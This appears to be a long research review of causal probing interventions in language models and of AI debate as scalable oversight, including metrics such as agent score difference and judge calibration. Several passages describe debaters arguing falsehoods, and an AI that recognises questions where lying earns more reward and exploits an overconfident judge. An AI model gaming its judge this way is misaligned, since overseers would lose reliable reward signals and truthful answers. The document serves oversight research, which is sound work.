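An intervention on the right direction may still change too little or too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in BERT, an older Google language model, in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* BERT had to supply the missing verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They used six methods to alter BERT's representation of whether the subject was singular or plural, then checked the result with validation probes, which are separate classifiers trained on other sentences.

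Completeness measures how close the validation probe's prediction comes to the intended one:

C = 1 − d(P_after, P_goal)

Here d is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The probe should give plural a probability of 1 if the goal is to turn singular into plural, and give singular and plural equal probability if the goal is to remove the information. In the second case, Canby and colleagues rescale d so that C still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity, S, measures how little the intervention changes a second probe's prediction about the nearby noun, "keys". (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for the gap in a probe's accuracy between real and shuffled labels.) Reliability is the harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low.

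| Method | What it does to the property | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Flips it, linear | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Flips it, nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | Flips it, nonlinear | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | Flips it, nonlinear | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | Removes it, linear | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Removes it, linear | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

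These results are for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. In layers 1 to 9 the nonlinear methods were the most reliable, and no method did well everywhere. BERT's accuracy on the task was 98.6% before any intervention, and more reliable interventions generally reduced it more.

The low completeness of the removal methods matters most for null results. INLP's score of 0.331 means that after the "removal" the probe still assigned, on average, about 83% probability to the subject's correct number. If a model's behaviour barely changes after such an intervention, the information may have survived. Davide and Collovà's failed attempt to correct false premises involved removing a probe's direction, so the information may have survived there too.

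Canby and colleagues' method also has a weakness, because they judge interventions by the accuracy of other probes. These validation probes were trained only on unaltered activations, and every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so the probes may misread activations from which a method has removed that information. The team acknowledges this and thinks it may explain the low scores. The experiment also covered only one model and two properties.

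### Activations outside their normal range

The patched value of 2 in the three-neuron network is an extreme case of a common problem. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three popular methods moved activations away from the distribution that ordinary inputs produce: adding a difference of means, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS.

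They constructed a small network to show how a difference of means, the type of direction that did best in most of Marks and Tegmark's comparisons, can succeed by the wrong route. The network answers "A" if any of three units is active. The third unit adds the first two numbers of the activation, subtracts the other two, and is active if the result is positive. It is silent for every natural example of either class. One class B example has the activation (0, 0, 1, 0), and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding them gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the third unit computes

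0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5

The other two units stay at 0. The network now answers "A", as the researcher hoped, but through a unit that no class A example activates.

Some departures from the normal range are harmless. If later layers ignore the unnatural part of an activation, it can't affect the output. Otherwise, whether it matters depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps altered activations close to averages of natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. They cautioned that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and they had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless.

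Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such a method by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful interventions depended on them. Across about 1.4 million interventions, the distance between an altered activation and its natural neighbours was a poor way to detect successes that used the wrong mechanism. On a pronoun task, its AUROC was only 0.21–0.46. These successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, so a researcher who screened out only the most unnatural activations would have kept many of them.

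Liu and Chen's own test holds each neuron in later layers within the range it shows on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. Similarly, holding the second neuron of the three-neuron network at 0 returns the output to 1. The test achieved an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When only the combination of neuron values was unnatural, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in some of these cases, but Liu and Chen regard the problem as unsolved.

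DAS was especially prone to finding the planted pathways. When these were of the easily detected kinds, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task ran mainly through them. Since DAS searches for whatever changes the output, this is a reason to distrust its successes when nobody has checked them further. But these rates come from models with pathways designed to be exploitable. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. About 30% did on one task in the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, but only with a version of DAS that had to avoid the directions carrying the genuine signal. The illusion therefore looks rarer in practice than Makelov and colleagues expected, although the test could have missed cases in which every neuron stays within its normal range.

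### Information stored more than once

Suppose two neurons are each 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, and a later step answers "True" if either of them is 1. Changing either neuron alone from 1 to 0 leaves the answer the same, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. But changing both reverses the answer.

Makelov and colleagues mention this possibility. They also mention backup components, which are normally inactive and take over when something disrupts the main ones. They cite 2023 work by McGrath and others showing that patching whole components of large language models can miss real contributions because of such backups. The circuit for the name task also has backup heads.

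Information that is spread out, rather than duplicated, can also produce a null result. Wu and colleagues trained a direction for each attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2, and none flipped any answers. Intervening on the heads' combined output flipped about 48% of answers, while intervening on the two most important heads together flipped less than 20%. The metric contributed to the null result for single heads, because a head that weakens the right answer without reversing it scores 0. Log-odds might have shown a partial contribution.

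Effects can cancel as well. Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the autoencoder latents that ranked high for both alignment with their truth probe and influence on the model's answer. The share of reversed answers rose until about 96 latents had been removed, then fell, because the lower-ranked latents pushed the answer the other way. Researchers can guard against these problems by altering several places at once, or by intervening on the residual stream, which collects the output of all earlier layers. But the larger the intervention, the harder it is to tell where the information is.

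### When causal evidence should overrule accuracy

If the claim is that a model uses a certain direction, causal evidence should take precedence. But the intervention has to work on prompts that weren't used to choose the direction, and its effect should persist after removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and keeping later neurons within their usual range. The last check matters most for directions found by a search. More freedom in the search makes success weaker evidence and failure stronger evidence, as with the freely chosen alternative weights in the attention dispute. DAS found an effective direction even in an MLP with random weights, so finding one in a trained MLP is weak evidence that the model uses it.

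A null effect should outweigh a probe's high accuracy only if the intervention changed the information and the researchers looked for other copies of it in the model. Otherwise, the null effect shows only that the model can work without the targeted direction at that layer, not that it doesn't use the concept.

Causal effect still doesn't matter for a probe that only has to flag falsehoods. When steering or editing a model, the goal is to change its behaviour, so it may not matter if the intervention works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues apply this reasoning to ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by editing one layer's weights. ROME can work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, so its success is evidence that editing a layer can change the fact, not that the fact is stored there. Edits still need to be tested in a range of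 contexts, because Grant and colleagues constructed a case in which the same intervention gave the intended answer in one context and a different answer in another.

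## AI debate: judge accuracy or the incentive to tell the truth

A truth probe examines a model's internals for signs that it is asserting something false, whereas debate tries to train the model so that false claims aren't rewarded, without examining its internals. Two AI systems argue over a question and a weaker judge picks the winner, and honesty should be the winning strategy. Most experiments score debate by judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge gets right after hearing the arguments. By this metric, debate has usually beaten the main procedure it is compared with, but it has often done little better than a judge who answers alone. In 2025 one group argued that judge accuracy was the wrong metric, because the point of debate is to change what an AI gains by telling the truth.

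### Why honesty should win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself and rewarding the winner. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

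Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point but has to assess only the last one, because Alice would have answered it if she could. Debate works only if, as they put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither agent gains by changing only its own) both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

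They supported this hope with an analogy from complexity theory in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. Alone, the algorithm can answer only fairly easy questions. If one agent gives it a solution to check, it can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. If two agents argue before it for many turns and play perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

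Suppose Alice claims in a debate that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many lie below 50 and how many lie above. Her two numbers have to add up to 26, so at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a false count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about seven rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Alice's only safe opening claim is therefore the true one, even though the judge never counts the primes.

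The first experiment was a game about images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels, three chosen by each debater. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. With pixels chosen by the debaters, the right digit won for 88.9% of the images, even though the honest debater had to beat all nine wrong digits. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. A search algorithm with full access to the judge chose the moves, so both debaters played close to their best, which has been much harder to arrange in debates conducted in words.

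### Experiments scored by judge accuracy

In two 2022 experiments with human debaters, debate did not significantly improve judge accuracy. Each debater had one turn in one experiment and two in the other. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then tested longer debates with practised debaters. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and were about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted from it. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could stop or continue.

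For comparison, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant. A coin flip decides which answer the consultant argues for, so the consultant is wrong half the time. They meant this as a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers and may reward whatever sounds true.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a just-significant difference (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, with no detectable difference. Part of the reason was that GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest human consultants, but 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, which was more often than when it argued for the right one (74%). The comparison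 was not perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same dataset. For each turn they generated 16 arguments and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with 900 words in total, and a tool marked which quotations really came from the story. These were the judges' accuracies:

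| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |

They also varied the debaters' skill by having 20 versions of four language models debate in a tournament. They rated each version with Elo, a chess system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time, and calculated separate ratings for arguing the right answer and the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and both this advantage and judge accuracy grew with their overall skill. But as consultants became more persuasive, the judge made more mistakes.

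Both studies gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) asked whether debate would also help when the judge was simply less capable. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three included an article hidden from the judge, five tested subjects such as mathematics, science and logic without one, and one included images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5.

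Debate beat consultancy on every task. It clearly beat direct answering by the judge only on the tasks with a hidden article, where the judge alone lacked the information needed to answer. Judges who could read the article did at least as well without a debate. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over direct answering, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that this weakened the case for debate. They described consultancy as probably a weak baseline, since its consultant is wrong half the time. They wrote that strong evidence for debate would be a significant lead over direct answering or a tie with judges who had read the article, and they saw neither. They remained optimistic, partly because they had tested existing models without training them to debate.

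In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates by self-play, and judges became more accurate. Training by self-play is closer to the original proposal than choosing the most persuasive of several arguments, but the metric was still judge accuracy.

### The objection to judge accuracy

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish between using an oversight procedure to catch a model's false statements while people are using the model, and using it to train a model for which honesty is the best strategy. They argue that what matters for training is whether the model gets more reward for arguing for the true answer than for the false one, so judge accuracy is the wrong metric.

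To measure this, they run the procedure twice on a question with two possible answers. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability of p_T. In the other run it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability of p_F. If the AI's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to its side, it earns log p_T for honesty and log p_F for lying. The agent score difference (ASD) is the gap between them:

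ASD = log p_T − log p_F

Suppose the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms, so the AI scores slightly higher by telling the truth. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs, and a judge can be easy to persuade in both.

The extreme case is a judge who always believes the AI. Both probabilities are then 1, so the ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0, and the AI earns the same reward whatever it says. Judge accuracy could still be high. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its own side on a sample of grade-school maths problems, it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who trusted it blindly would have been right just as often. That accuracy would come entirely from the model already being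 honest, and would disappear with a dishonest model, which is the case oversight exists for.

This is a good argument against scoring a training method by judge accuracy when the AI picks its own side, and its strength doesn't depend on how debate performed. Kenton and colleagues had already found something similar in practice. When a consultant chose which answer to defend, the judge was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. Judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice in debate.

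### What the new metric changes

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that for one form of debate ASD is equivalent to a judge score. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write their arguments at the same time. If the debaters are identical, swapping their sides produces the same transcript, because one copy always argues for the true answer and the other for the false one. The judge therefore reaches the same verdict in both runs, so p_F = 1 − p_T and

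ASD = log(p_T / (1 − p_T))

For debate, ASD rises with the judge's confidence in the truth (p_T). It is 1.39 when p_T is 0.8 and 0 when p_T is 0.5. If the debate misleads the judge and p_T is 0.3, ASD is −0.85, so lying earns a higher score than telling the truth. Nobody can therefore use ASD to defend a debate whose judge gets the answer wrong, and switching to it can only re-rank the methods that debate competes with.

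Even there the effect is smaller than the objection suggests. In the main experiments, the consultant argued for each answer half the time. The average probability that the judge gives to the right answer is then

½ [p_T + (1 − p_F)] = ½ + ½ (p_T − p_F)

In the example with 0.8 and 0.6, judge accuracy under random assignment is 0.6. This accuracy already measures how much better the truth does than a lie, so a judge who believes everything gets 50%, no better than guessing. The results of Michael and colleagues show that the same holds when counting wins instead of averaging probabilities. The win rates for honest human consultants are estimated from the other figures, assuming an even split between right and wrong answers.

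| Procedure | Judge accuracy | Wins when arguing the truth | Wins when arguing the falsehood | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
| Human consultancy | 74% | about 88% | 40% | about 48 points |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 78% | 22% | 56 points |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 74% | 13% | 61 points |

Accuracy and the difference in wins rank debate and consultancy in the same order. A human consultant who lied won 40% of the time, while a lying debater won 16%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues want a metric to capture this difference in incentives, and the accuracy figures reflected it.

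Taking logarithms can change how judges rank. A judge with p_T = 0.8 and p_F = 0.6 gives the right answer an average probability of 0.6 and has an ASD of 0.29. A more sceptical judge with p_T = 0.45 and p_F = 0.3 has a lower average, 0.575, but a higher ASD, 0.41. Which ranking is better depends on whether developers would reward an AI with the logarithm of the judge's probability. If they rewarded it with the probability itself, the first judge would give the stronger incentive to tell the truth.

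With ASD, researchers don't have to assume how often an AI will lie. Randomly assigning the AI a side assumes it lies half the time, and letting current models choose a side makes the result depend on how honest they are now. ASD also lets researchers treat a judge who answers alone as a training method, because an AI rewarded for agreeing with that judge is in effect learning from the judge's own labels, as in ordinary supervised learning. Debate should therefore have to beat that baseline, and Kenton and colleagues found mixed results when they compared the two.

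### A small benchmark on maths problems

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their metric on 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer for each. The judge was always GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The five AI agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The calculator was a new way to make the agent stronger than the judge, replacing a hidden text.

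Besides debate, consultancy and the judge alone, the team tested a procedure in which the judge reads one argument and asks no questions. They called it Propaganda and used it to imitate training on human ratings. To avoid infinite values when a probability is 0, they replaced logarithms with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors. In the form they give, the squares cancel:

ASD = −[(p_T − 1)² + p_F²] + [p_T² + (p_F − 1)²] = 2(p_T − p_F)

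This version runs from −2 to 2. With it, the judge's average probability for the right answer under random assignment is ½ + ASD/4, which is the formula used in the table's third column. The last column is a separate score for the judge, which is always negative and better when closer to 0. It gives more weight to the run in which the AI argues for the answer that earns the AI more.

| Procedure | ASD | Average probability for the right answer | Expected judge score |
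|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.84 to 0.86 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.81 | −0.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 0.81 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.57 to 0.59 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

Debate came first on both metrics, and consultancy came last. The main difference is that Propaganda ties with the judge alone on ASD but is clearly behind it on the judge's score. So the new metric barely changes the ranking in the group's own data, and the Brier version could not have changed it, because it is a rescaled average of the judge's probabilities and must give the same ranking as that average.

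Debate raised the average probability for the right answer modestly, from 0.81 for the unaided judge to about 0.85. This fits the small or absent gains that Kenton and colleagues found on tasks without a hidden article. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe their experiment as small and demonstrative and call for more questions to increase its statistical significance.

Surprisingly, the judge did much worse after talking to a consultant than after talking to no one, although reading a single argument did little harm. The team suspects that the conversation itself made the judge, GPT-4o-mini, easier to manipulate. The prompts may also have contributed, because consultants were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge, while debaters and Propaganda agents were told to argue as well as they could for the answer they were given. With one weak judge model, the experiment can't show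 whether better judges would be misled in the same way.

Like Khan and colleagues, they found that the truth had a larger advantage when debaters were more persuasive. The trend was positive in all four versions of debate, but in consultancy it was positive in two and negative in two. With only five agents, though, each trend rests on very few data points. All the results also depend on prompts that tell a model to argue honestly or dishonestly, and on questions whose answers are known. A model that had learned to deceive on its own might lie differently from one following instructions, a limitation the earlier debate experiments share.

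An average ASD can also hide the questions on which lying earns more than honesty. Suppose honesty earns much more than lying on 90 questions and slightly less on the other 10. The average is high, but an AI that could recognise the 10 would maximise its reward by lying on them. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest studying the worst cases in future work. In simultaneous debate between identical debaters, judge accuracy already shows how common these questions are. The judge favours the right answer exactly when honesty earns more, so an accuracy of 90% means that lying earns more on the remaining 10%.

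### Debaters that have not finished training

Kenton and colleagues offered a different defence of debate. The theory predicts accurate supervision only once training has converged, meaning that the debaters have settled into their best strategies for the judge, but their debaters were existing models that had only been told to debate. They also suspected that their judges were at a disadvantage, because developers tune language models to answer questions directly, not to weigh two opposing cases. Researchers could test that by training judges on debates, and if the trained judges failed, that would count against debate.

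The point about convergence is true, but it casts doubt on good results as much as on bad ones, because untrained debaters can make debate look better or worse than it would be at equilibrium. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a mistake that better debaters should make less often. They also warned that strong dishonest strategies might exist that their participants never discovered or gave up on too easily. Some of the 84% accuracy would then be due to weak lying, much as GPT-4's poor lies had made consultancy look better.

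The limited evidence on stronger debaters mostly favours debate. Judge accuracy rose with persuasiveness in the experiments of Khan and colleagues and with self-play training in those of Arnesen and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues also saw accuracy improve with stronger debaters, but less than earlier studies had reported. None of this shows what happens when training is complete. Irving and colleagues worried that real systems would reach only approximately optimal play, and that two agents might learn honesty, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to one that went back to lying.

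Theorists also consider accuracy. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debate as a zero-sum game and defines debate error as the distance between the debate's outcome and the true answer. Experimenters measure something close to this, but based on how the agents actually play rather than how they should play.

Later theoretical work has looked for procedures with stronger guarantees. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) builds on the principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), that paper and a 2026 study of procedures with a single AI prove guarantees against dishonest agents, but they give the human a different role from that of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. That everyday situation has the structure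 of consultancy, so the guarantees don't automatically apply to it. The right thing to measure there is the judge's accuracy with the model actually in use.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap in ability between judge and debaters grows. They ran debates among more than a dozen language models, with 20 questions from each of four datasets, and gave each model separate Elo ratings as a judge and as a debater trying to defeat the judge. They compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply.

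On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating a judge as debaters. Results on two other datasets were similar, and on the fourth, BoolQ, ratings for both roles were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues find this promising, since a judge that improves can stay effective against very persuasive debaters. But it is less encouraging than the result of Khan and colleagues, because if stronger debaters helped the judge find the truth, their ratings for defeating it should have fallen with ability.

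They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the debaters were 400 points above the judge in general ability. Models of intermediate strength could oversee one another in steps, but every step had to succeed. Debate's estimated success rate was 51.7%, compared with 9.4–13.5% in three other oversight games. But a judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right half the time, while random players in the other games almost never win, so most of debate's apparent lead comes from the higher success rate of guessing. At 51.7%, honesty would win only about 3 percentage points more often than lying. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the general ratings of all the models in the study span only 274 points.

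That figure is a problem for debate by either metric. When honest and dishonest debaters win almost equally often, the judge is close to guessing and the AI has almost no reason to tell the truth. Debate could still work if training changed the arguments so that a weak judge could follow the honest side more easily. To test this, researchers could use questions without a hidden text, train debaters against a much weaker judge until their strategies stop improving, and check whether the judge answers more accurately than it does alone.

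## AI debate: calibrated judges and the quality of training rewards

When developers train debaters, the judge's verdict determines the reward, and its size can depend on the judge's confidence. For example, each debater might receive the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to its answer. A liar who convinces the judge completely then gets the maximum reward, while a liar who leaves the judge at 55% gets little more than the honest opponent. Both debates count as the same error if researchers measure only the judge's accuracy. Some researchers therefore also score the judge's confidence, since a judge who reports doubt when the arguments are confusing does less damage to training than one who is certain and wrong.

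### Scoring confidence

A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it backs at 70% are correct. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, for instance 10 points wide, and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

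where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and n is the total. A perfectly calibrated judge scores 0, but so does a useless one. If half the answers are true, a judge who always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated and gives developers no information.

Proper scoring rules avoid this problem because they reward informative reports as well as calibrated ones. A rule is strictly proper if a judge gets the best expected score only by reporting its real belief. Paying judges in proportion to the probability they gave the right answer is not proper, since a judge who is 80% sure would expect to earn most by claiming 100%. The Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), is proper. If an answer has probability q of being right and the judge reports r, the expected score is

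q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

A lower score is better, and only r = q gives the minimum. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the right answer. It is also proper, but a higher score is better, and its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

### Equally accurate judges, different rewards

Suppose two judges are each right in 80% of debates. The calibrated judge always reports 0.8 for its choice, and the overconfident judge always reports 0.99. Their Brier scores are

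0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99² ≈ 0.196

Always reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, so the overconfident judge still does better than that on this measure. On the log score, using natural logarithms, the overconfident judge does worse, averaging −0.93 compared with −0.69 for always reporting 0.5. The calibrated judge averages −0.50.

If each debater's reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to their answer, a debater who lies successfully receives −0.22 from the calibrated judge and −0.01 from the overconfident one, almost the maximum of 0. The honest opponent receives −1.61 and −4.61, respectively. When the judge is wrong, the reward for lying therefore exceeds the reward for honesty by 4.60 with the overconfident judge, compared with 1.39 with the calibrated one.

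The overconfident judge exaggerates the reward for honesty in the same way in the 80% of debates that it gets right. This raises its agent score difference (ASD), the gap between what an AI earns by arguing for the true answer and for the false one, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed as a replacement for judge accuracy. For identical debaters and a judge with accuracy a and constant confidence c,

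ASD = (2a − 1) · ln(c / (1 − c))

For any judge who is right more than half the time, ASD rises with the judge's reported confidence c, whether or not the extra confidence is justified. Accuracy, calibration and ASD can each rank a different judge first, as happens when the comparison includes an underconfident judge who is right 90% of the time but always reports 0.6.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | ASD |
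|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident | 80% | 0.19 | 0.196 | 2.76 |
| Underconfident | 90% | 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.32 |

Developers could match the overconfident judge's high ASD by multiplying the calibrated judge's rewards by 3.3, so it is less impressive than it looks. Whether or not they did so, a debater that could recognise the questions the overconfident judge gets wrong would earn far more by exploiting them. The underconfident judge is the easiest to fix. Developers who had some questions with known answers could replace every 0.6 with 0.9, which would lower its Brier score to 0.09, the best of all the judges. Rescaling can often improve a judge's calibration in this way, but it cannot make the judge pick the right answer more often.

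### What experiments found

Michael and colleagues, who compared human and GPT-4 debaters with single consultants, asked judges for probabilities throughout each session and scored them with a proper rule:

S = log₂ p − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability for the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Each debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The scores determined leaderboard rankings, not pay.

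| Procedure | ECE of final verdicts | Judge's average score | Information gained per round (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0.11 | −0.89 | 0.09 |
| Human consultancy | 0.17 | −1.24 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 debate | 0.16 | −1.20 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 0.17 | −1.16 | 0.01 |

A judge who reported 50% and stopped immediately would score −1, and on average only the judges of human debates did better. The length penalty explains part of this, but not all. Judges in GPT-4 consultancies were right 80% of the time. Before the penalty, always reporting 80% confidence in their answer would have earned them −0.72, but they earned roughly −0.95 because their confident mistakes cancelled most of the benefit of being right so often. The calibration errors are rough estimates because each procedure had only 76 to 154 sessions.

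Judges were overconfident under every procedure when they reported 90–100% confidence. Even in human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. GPT-4 debates had the lowest calibration error when Michael and colleagues counted the probabilities from every round. They attributed this to the many reports between 50% and 60%, so the low error largely reflects how little those judges had learned.

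Khan and colleagues also found that human judges had lower Brier scores in debate than in consultancy. The judges were underconfident in debates, although the interface accepted only confidences from 5% to 95%, which ruled out the most extreme mistakes. In debates without judge questions, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. The judges must therefore have been right on about 77% of the discarded questions. Discarding doubtful verdicts is useful even if the judge is badly calibrated, as long as accuracy tends to rise with confidence. Calibration matters when developers want to estimate the accuracy of the remaining verdicts without having the answers.

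Kenton and colleagues asked their AI judges only for an answer, so their large comparison contains no confidence data. They read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Of the 12 on logic puzzles, 11 failed because the judge reasoned badly, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. Of the 12 on common misconceptions, 6 failed because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it in its own favor. The judge could have reported a confidence near 50% on those six, but because it had to pick an answer, the dishonest side got a full win.

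Both studies with human judges used stories that the judges knew nothing about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used a subject on which people already had opinions. GPT-4o argued about 121 factual claims before 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. The Brier score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy, and judges in both were overconfident when their stated confidence was above 80%.

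If Rahman and colleagues used the form of the Brier score given above, their consultancy judges scored worse than someone who reported 50% every time, and their debate judges scored slightly worse than someone who reported 70% every time and was right 70% of the time (0.21). Part of the reason may be that judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100 with only two possible answers, so a hesitant judge could report 30% for the answer they preferred, when its probability should be at least 50%. Judges with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong answer also became more confident in it, by 20.0 points after consultancy and 9.9 after debate.

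### Debate as a source of reward labels

Unlike these studies, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) scored the verdicts as rewards for answers that a model had produced itself, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge, who could see the problem and the solution, labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The paper compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic, and with answer-only judging, in which the judge saw the solution and no further argument.

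Their main metric was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions. They avoided accuracy because it overrates judges who nearly always give the same verdict, a problem that exists however well debate performs. If a proposer is right 74% of the time, a judge who approves everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | Judge checked the solution, consultancy | Judge checked the solution, debate |
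|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

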